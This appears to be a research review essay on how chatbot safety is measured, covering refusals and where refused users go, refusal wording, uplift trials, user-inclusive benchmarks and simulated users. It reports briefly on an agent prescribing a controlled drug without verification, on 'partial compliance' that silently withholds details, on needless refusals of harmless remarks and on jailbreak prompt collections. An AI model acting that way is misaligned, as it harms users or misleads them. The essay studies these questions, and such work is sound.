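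This is a plausible account of how refusals lead users to switch developers, though the market shares come from a model of votes, not from observing anyone switch. It also leaves open whether switching does harm. If a person with bad intentions moves to a weaker model that gives worse instructions, k may be lower than h for that person, in which case the refusal has helped even though another model answered. For someone who needs medical advice, a weaker model is more likely to be wrong, so k may be higher. The same refusal policy can therefore meet the break-even condition for misuse but not for medical advice.

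### What refused users report

Interviews can show where people went after a refusal and why, which chat records can't. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal.

One interviewee was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him and told him to seek help, but he later thought it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so in terms of the break-even condition, he had a source with a low k close by.

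Another, who managed a disability, had no such option. She said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad". She was wary of the American crisis line, 988, because it had checked her location before and because a call can bring the police to a person's door. Doing without leaves someone like her worse off, so u is not zero.

A third interviewee had only remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot told him it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt he was no longer in a safe place to talk. This refusal could prevent little harm, so h was close to zero and almost any bad reaction would outweigh the benefit.

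Survey participants also read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Together, the two groups rated long-term effects higher than short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49), which fits the experience of the man who later accepted his refusal. But most of the accounts came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences, and the raters were imagining the effects. The survey also included only 13 users who had been refused, far too few to estimate how many people go elsewhere.

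Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a refusal can itself raise the risk. They suggest that a person in distress who has confided in a chatbot may take a sudden scripted refusal as rejection, feel ashamed, and become less willing to ask anyone for help. This would raise u above its level before the person opened the chatbot, making the refusal worse than having no chatbot. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and support it with an analogy to therapists who abandon patients and a few users' accounts.

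It might affect many people. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about a million people a week if there are 700 million users. At that scale, even a slight overestimate or underestimate of u would matter.

### Other barriers, and where people went

Researchers have measured displacement more directly for other kinds of barrier. The closest parallel is American laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. Twenty-five states have passed such laws since 2023, and some prominent sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in those states.

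*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* tracked individual people's browsing and found that time on adult sites fell by roughly 10%. Of every 100 hours previously spent on the top sites, about 50 had been on sites that never blocked anyone. Another 30 continued on the blocked sites through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Ten moved from sites that obeyed the law to sites that didn't, and the remaining ten were no longer spent on adult sites.

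Only 50 of those hours met a barrier, so 60% of the affected time stayed on the sites that complied with the laws, 20% moved to sites that ignored them, and 20% stopped. If the risk per hour is h on the complying sites and k on the others, and stopping carries no risk, the average risk per affected hour went from h to 0.6h + 0.2k. The laws therefore increased harm only if k is more than twice h, and the browsing data can't show whether it is.

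Search data alone would have suggested that nearly everyone moved from sites that complied with age-verification laws to sites that didn't. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states that passed these laws with an estimate of what they would have been without the laws. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, and searches for the largest one that didn't were up 48.1%. But the percentages start from different totals, so the fall and the rise may not be similar numbers of searches, and people can search for a site without visiting it.

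These numbers don't transfer directly to chatbots. Opening a second chatbot takes less effort than setting up a VPN, which suggests that more refused users would find a way to continue. But a passing question is easier to drop than a habit. The browsing figures also count hours, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of the time that moved.

A barrier can lose all its benefit if people switch to something more dangerous. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, introduced a version of the pill that was harder to misuse. Evans, Lieber and Power, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), found that heroin deaths began to climb a month later, and rose faster in places where heroin had been easier to get. They concluded that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. The break-even condition shows that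 this can happen even if most people quit rather than switch, provided the alternative is deadly enough. However, addiction makes people unusually determined to find a substitute, and heroin deaths may also have been rising for other reasons.

Bans on online communities have turned out better, at least for the sites that imposed them. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that after Reddit closed several abusive forums in 2015, more of their members than expected stopped using the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. This doesn't show how the people who left behaved elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied this in 2021 for two other forums whose members set up their own websites. The new sites had fewer active users and fewer newcomers, but members of one of them, formerly r/The_Donald, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization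 than before, so in that case d fell while k rose.

These findings partly support the usual defence of refusals, that many people give up when they meet an obstacle. A fifth of the affected browsing time disappeared even though other sites were easy to reach, and the new forums lost much of their audience. Refusals could have the same effect on idle or impulsive requests. They will probably do least to stop the people who most want an answer, and those people may account for most of the risk from dangerous requests.

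### How the wording changes the reaction

Developers can choose how a model refuses a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans each judge eight replies to requests, such as one for classic jokes, while imagining either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. Other replies were refusals with an explanation, refusals with an offer of help on a safer topic, and "partial compliance", which gives general information but leaves out usable details without saying so.

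People liked full answers best, whatever reason they imagined. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom replied this way. But the people were playing a part and rating single replies, so their ratings don't show whether anyone would really have kept using the chatbot.

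Behaviour in real conversations suggests the same, but the evidence is weaker. Kireyev found that short refusals by GPT-4 Turbo reduced continued use by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals also got more votes. Neither study could vary the wording at random, so models may have written longer refusals to users who were more patient or more sympathetic.

Whether a refusal seems to blame the user appears to matter, as well as its length. Tang's interviewees preferred refusals that cited the system's limits to ones that implied the user had done something wrong. One liked how Replika, a companion app, apologised and said it was still learning how to talk about the subject. This fits the higher win rate of technical refusals in Pasch's study, although those refusals also answered different requests from the other refusals.

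The reply people like best isn't necessarily the safest. Someone who asks about two drain cleaners and gets general remarks about ventilation may not notice that the chatbot has avoided the question, and may take the lack of a warning as permission. This would resemble the implied truth effect, in which people take a missing label as a sign of approval. The interviewee with a disability came to prefer blunt refusals because softer ones looked like a continuation of the conversation, which made it harder for her to tell that she had been refused.

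A refusal reduces harm more reliably if it changes where people go. In the drain example, if 40% of refused users went to the forum, the average risk was 1.6%, higher than the 1% from answering. Suppose the refusal also gave the number of a poison helpline, and half of the users who would have gone to the forum called it instead, lowering their risk from 4% to 0.5%. The average would fall to 0.9%, making refusing safer than answering. A test that only counts refusals would give both refusals the same score.

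## How to read a model's safety score

A safety score is good evidence of how a model behaves under test conditions. If a chatbot tells a tester to mix two cleaners that react dangerously, that response is a real fault, and the developer can start fixing it without knowing how many customers would have followed the advice. Scores also allow a fair comparison between versions of a model, as long as each version gets the same prompts, instructions and marking.

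A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If a model answers 500 randomly chosen questions without one unsafe reply, its true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 per million replies. Test questions are rarely a random sample of what people ask, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A better score also doesn't show why a model improved. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more generally capable. Critics call it "safetywashing" when developers present such gains as progress on safety. The same gain in capability could make the model more useful to someone who intends harm.

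A component with a good record can also cause accidents in a new setting. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued that one of the plane's new subsystems had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX, pilots didn't know about the differences, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

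Suppose a household-advice chatbot gives unsafe replies to 20 of 500 test questions about cleaning products, or 4%, down from 8% for the previous version. To estimate how many accidents the chatbot will cause or prevent, the developer has to find out who uses it, what they ask, how often they act on unsafe replies, what they would do without it, and how their habits change.

A chatbot might give an unsafe reply to 12% of the users who don't mention a product they have already poured down the drain, because it doesn't ask. If these people are a quarter of real users, and the others ask questions like those in the test, 6% of replies across all users are unsafe.

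People act on half of those unsafe replies. Another ten people in every 1,000 get a safe reply but misread or ignore it and do something dangerous. Without the chatbot, the same 1,000 people would have read the label or searched the web, and 50 of them would have done something dangerous.

| What the estimate takes into account | Dangerous acts per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|
| The test score, if everyone follows every reply | 40 |
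| Questions as people really ask them, if everyone follows every reply | 60 |
| People act on only half of the unsafe replies | 30 |
| Ten people misread or ignore a safe reply | 40 |
| The same people without the chatbot | 50 |

The chatbot prevents ten dangerous acts per 1,000 jobs. Its final figure matches the test's 4% only because the corrections happen to cancel out. If labels and websites were better and only 30 people would have done something dangerous without the chatbot, a model with the same score would cause ten extra dangerous acts.

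These figures can also change after release. If months of good answers lead people to act on three-quarters of the unsafe replies instead of half, the total rises to 55 and the chatbot does more harm than the alternatives. Easy advice might encourage people to take on jobs they would have avoided. If the number of jobs rises by more than 25%, people will get more cleaning done but have more accidents than without the chatbot, even though each job is safer.

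Some of the developer's figures can be rough. In this example, the chatbot stops being beneficial when people act on more than two-thirds of its unsafe replies, so if the developer doesn't know whether the real share is 50% or 80%, it should measure that first. It should also track the worst accidents separately, because a simple count gives a brief cough the same weight as a hospital stay. If the chatbot refuses some questions, the estimate has to include what people do after being refused.

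The test better supports a narrower claim, that the new version is safer than the old one. If the improvement carries over to incomplete questions, the new version gives half as many unsafe replies. People already act on half of the old version's unsafe replies, so even if they acted on every one from the new version, they would act on no more unsafe replies than they do now. The developer therefore has fairly good reason to replace the old version, but much weaker reason to tell customers that either version is safer than reading the label.

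### When a test is too alarming

The same steps can show that a model is less dangerous than its test results suggest. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help novices learn laboratory skills that could be used for harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory.

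Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. They knew the goals but got no instructions for reaching them. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

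Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without models and 40% with them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

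Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

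On the core tasks, the study found no benefit from using the models, which is good news when the skill is dangerous. The benchmarks had suggested a larger effect partly because they don't test whether a novice can get good advice from a model and carry it out by hand. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to one. The models also made mistakes, such as often recommending the wrong materials for one task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

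People without models misjudged how much a model would have helped them. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became more convinced that it would have helped, while people with models became less convinced that models were helpful.

The trial measured the average effect on novices, so it doesn't show that language models are harmless in this field. A trained biologist might ask better questions and spot more mistakes, and newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so their success rates may overstate what a novice could achieve elsewhere.

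### Tests that include the user

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that developers report a ratio like Hong's 0.79 whenever they study dangerous uses:

uplift ratio = performance with the model ÷ performance with ordinary tools

A ratio of 1 means that the model makes no difference, and 5 means that people do five times as well with it. The same ratio can be used for accidents by counting dangerous acts instead of successes, in which case lower is better. In the cleaning example it is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the model alone, to find out whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its output.

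Their paper is a proposal with no new experiment, but it collects earlier results. Anthropic published ratios from 1.5 to 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, without sample sizes. OpenAI got a ratio of 1.15 on related research tasks in an experiment with 100 people, and that result could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By that standard, Hong's trial is more informative than it first appears, because its interval excludes a fivefold increase. Whether a 2.6-fold increase would be acceptable depends on how many people try and how much damage one success could do, which the ratio doesn't measure.

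The ratio is also unreliable when success is rare, because chance alone can make it infinite. This happens when nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But if everyone in two groups the size of Hong's had a 2% chance of success with or without the model, about one such trial in six would produce an infinite ratio.

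Even a large trial can miss how real attackers behave. Researchers can't ask participants to cause harm, so volunteers work on harmless substitute tasks. A determined attacker may try for longer than a volunteer, and success at the substitute task may not predict success at the harmful one.

For everyday questions, researchers can include people in the tests much more cheaply. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited people online to answer 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark, covering mathematics, physics and moral judgement, with a chatbot's help. Some used GPT-4o and others used Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. When the models worked alone and could answer in their own words, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate. Its lead shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 among people who first tried the question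 themselves.

GPT-4o's users still did better, so the ranking didn't reverse. But a company choosing between the two models might now prefer the smaller one if it costs much less to run.

The test poorly imitated how people used the models. Users more or less copied the question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly on its own in all 50 attempts but that its users got wrong. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. Often the user had asked a slightly different question or left out something essential, such as part of a maths problem.

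People still benefited from the chatbots. Those who answered a question before consulting the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers with its help and abandoned only 10% of their right ones.

Changing the test's answer format could have closed some of the gap between the test and real use without involving people. Many benchmarks make a model reply with a single letter, and scores from this format differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 points. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points.

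*ChatBench* still doesn't test how people decide what to ask in real use, because every participant received a question and a small bonus for answering it correctly. It also measures accuracy instead of harm. Its comparison group worked without any tools, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than a search engine.

### How far simulated users can help

A developer could test far more conversations if a language model played the user. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, either with instructions alone or after training it on real conversations from their study. They checked how well each method predicted which new questions real users would get right, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is useless.

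| Method | Correlation for GPT-4o's users | Correlation for Llama's users |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user with instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than a test with no user. Like the simulated patients in the Oxford experiment, it made too few of the mistakes people make. Training improved its predictions, but for Llama they were only slightly better than those from the test with no user.

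These results are a reason for caution about larger simulations. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents, which can use tools such as a clinic's prescription system, in 132 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the users, simulated the tools and judged the results. In one example, an agent prescribed a controlled drug on a simulated user's instructions, without any verification. Agents showed some kind of safety risk in 62% of more than 8,000 simulated conversations. The team chose difficult scenarios, many with malicious users, so agents in ordinary use probably go wrong far less often.

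The simulation found problems that single prompts missed. Zhou and colleagues adapted scenarios from three collections of prompts designed to break chatbots' safety rules. GPT-4 Turbo behaved unsafely more often when the conversation continued over several turns with the two older collections, but not with the third, which came out after the model. They suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model on the older prompts, which would partly explain its good single-prompt results.

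A conversation can also make an agent safer. When the agent asked for missing information, some well-meaning simulated users supplied it, which helped the agent avoid a mistake. A test that allows only one message per user would count a sensible question from the agent as an incomplete answer.

Human reviewers found the simulated users believable in 92% of 100 sampled conversations. But even if each one sounds like a real person, simulated users as a group may be more patient or better at explaining themselves than the public. Zhou and colleagues caution against concluding that simulated users can fully replace real ones.

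Another inexpensive method, used by Kempermann and colleagues, is to rate the same reply for different users. This helps account for who uses the model, which an average score hides. When the prompt included up to five personal details, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 out of 7 to almost 4, but they were still about a point lower than when the rater knew nothing about the user.

It made no significant difference whether the prompts contained the details users said they would probably disclose or those professionals considered most relevant. The two lists largely matched, sharing an average of 4.5 of the top five details for health questions and 3.75 for finance. People may therefore know which facts matter, but they don't necessarily type them, since many Oxford participants left out important symptoms. The profiles also don't cover longer conversations or chatbots that remember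 facts from earlier ones, and nobody acted on the advice.

None of these tests measure harm that builds up over months. Ibrahim and colleagues propose "interactive evaluations", which would track how a model's behaviour affects people's beliefs, feelings and actions, including after the conversation ends. They discuss, for example, a user who relies on a sympathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional. A rater might approve of every reply, so to detect this harm, researchers would have to measure whether the person sought professional help.

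The proposal describes methods but doesn't test them. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a study by Phang and colleagues that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the same users about their emotional wellbeing. Such records show how people behave in actual use, but rarely what caused a change. Experiments can show causes, but they take place under artificial conditions and usually last a single session. Neither approach is likely to detect slower changes in institutions, such as a profession adapting its practices to AI.

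### Cost and delay

Models can change faster than researchers publish studies of people using them. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data for the Oxford experiment in October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The lead could therefore have changed hands about nine times between the end of the Oxford data collection and publication.

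A serious objection to requiring a human trial before every release is that the results could describe a model that few people still use. Delaying a better model also leaves people using a worse one.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. People keep using models after better ones come out, and a developer can act on its own results without waiting for a journal to publish them. Bean and colleagues collected their data in about three months.

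The cost of these studies also varies widely. The Oxford participants received less than £3,000 in total, and basic pay for the 650 participants in Chang and colleagues' main study came to $3,250. These sums leave out bonuses, fees and the researchers' time, but they are small for a company that trains language models. Hong's trial, by contrast, took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time in a fully equipped laboratory. Cost is a good reason not to repeat a trial like Hong's every few weeks, but it doesn't justify never testing a medical chatbot on ordinary people.

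Developers can save money and time by running cheap tests on every version and human trials only when something important has changed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from older models to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift. A developer could then estimate a new version's uplift from its scores, and run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the estimate crosses a set threshold.

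This could save a lot of work, but it would need far more data than researchers have now. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected used different tasks, and many had few participants or didn't report how many. Scores are also imperfect predictors of people's results. Even when Chang and colleagues combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone, the correlation with people's accuracy using the model was only 0.55 to 0.63. And if people become less careful as models improve, a formula based on older models will underestimate the harm.

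Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a more direct way to reuse human studies. If an experiment shows that a particular model behaviour leads people to worse outcomes, developers can test later versions for that behaviour without recruiting anyone. For example, a developer could send every new version the incomplete headache description from the Oxford experiment and check whether the reply includes a question about how suddenly the pain began. This test would cost little more than an ordinary benchmark, but it would use a description that a person actually wrote.

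The parts of the estimate go out of date at different speeds, so a developer might measure them on a schedule like this:

| What to measure | How | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | Fixed prompts, including real messages from earlier studies | Every version |
| What people ask and leave out | Usage records or recorded conversations | When the product or its users change |
| How often people act on unsafe replies | An experiment with known errors | After a large change in accuracy or in how the product presents answers |
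| What people would do without the model | A control group free to use its normal resources | When those resources change |
| Serious accidents | Surveys and incident reports | Continuously after release |

Findings about people may still hold after a model is updated. Patients may keep leaving out symptoms whichever chatbot they use, and people will probably still find it easier to check a quotation against a document than to check a prediction.

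Error rates and uplift ratios go out of date much faster. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both came out during their trial, so the trial measured the effect of having the latest models available rather than that of any one version. The result depends less on a single product, but it still reflects the models available in the summer of 2025. Evidence that a model gives novices little dangerous help is especially likely to go out of date, because later models may overcome the problems that held those novices back.

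What people do instead of using a model also changes over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI-written summaries in search results to keep their control group free of language models. Outside a laboratory, someone who decides not to use a particular chatbot may still read such a summary or open a different chatbot. A control group from 2024 may therefore no longer show what people would do without a particular model, even if the model hasn't changed.
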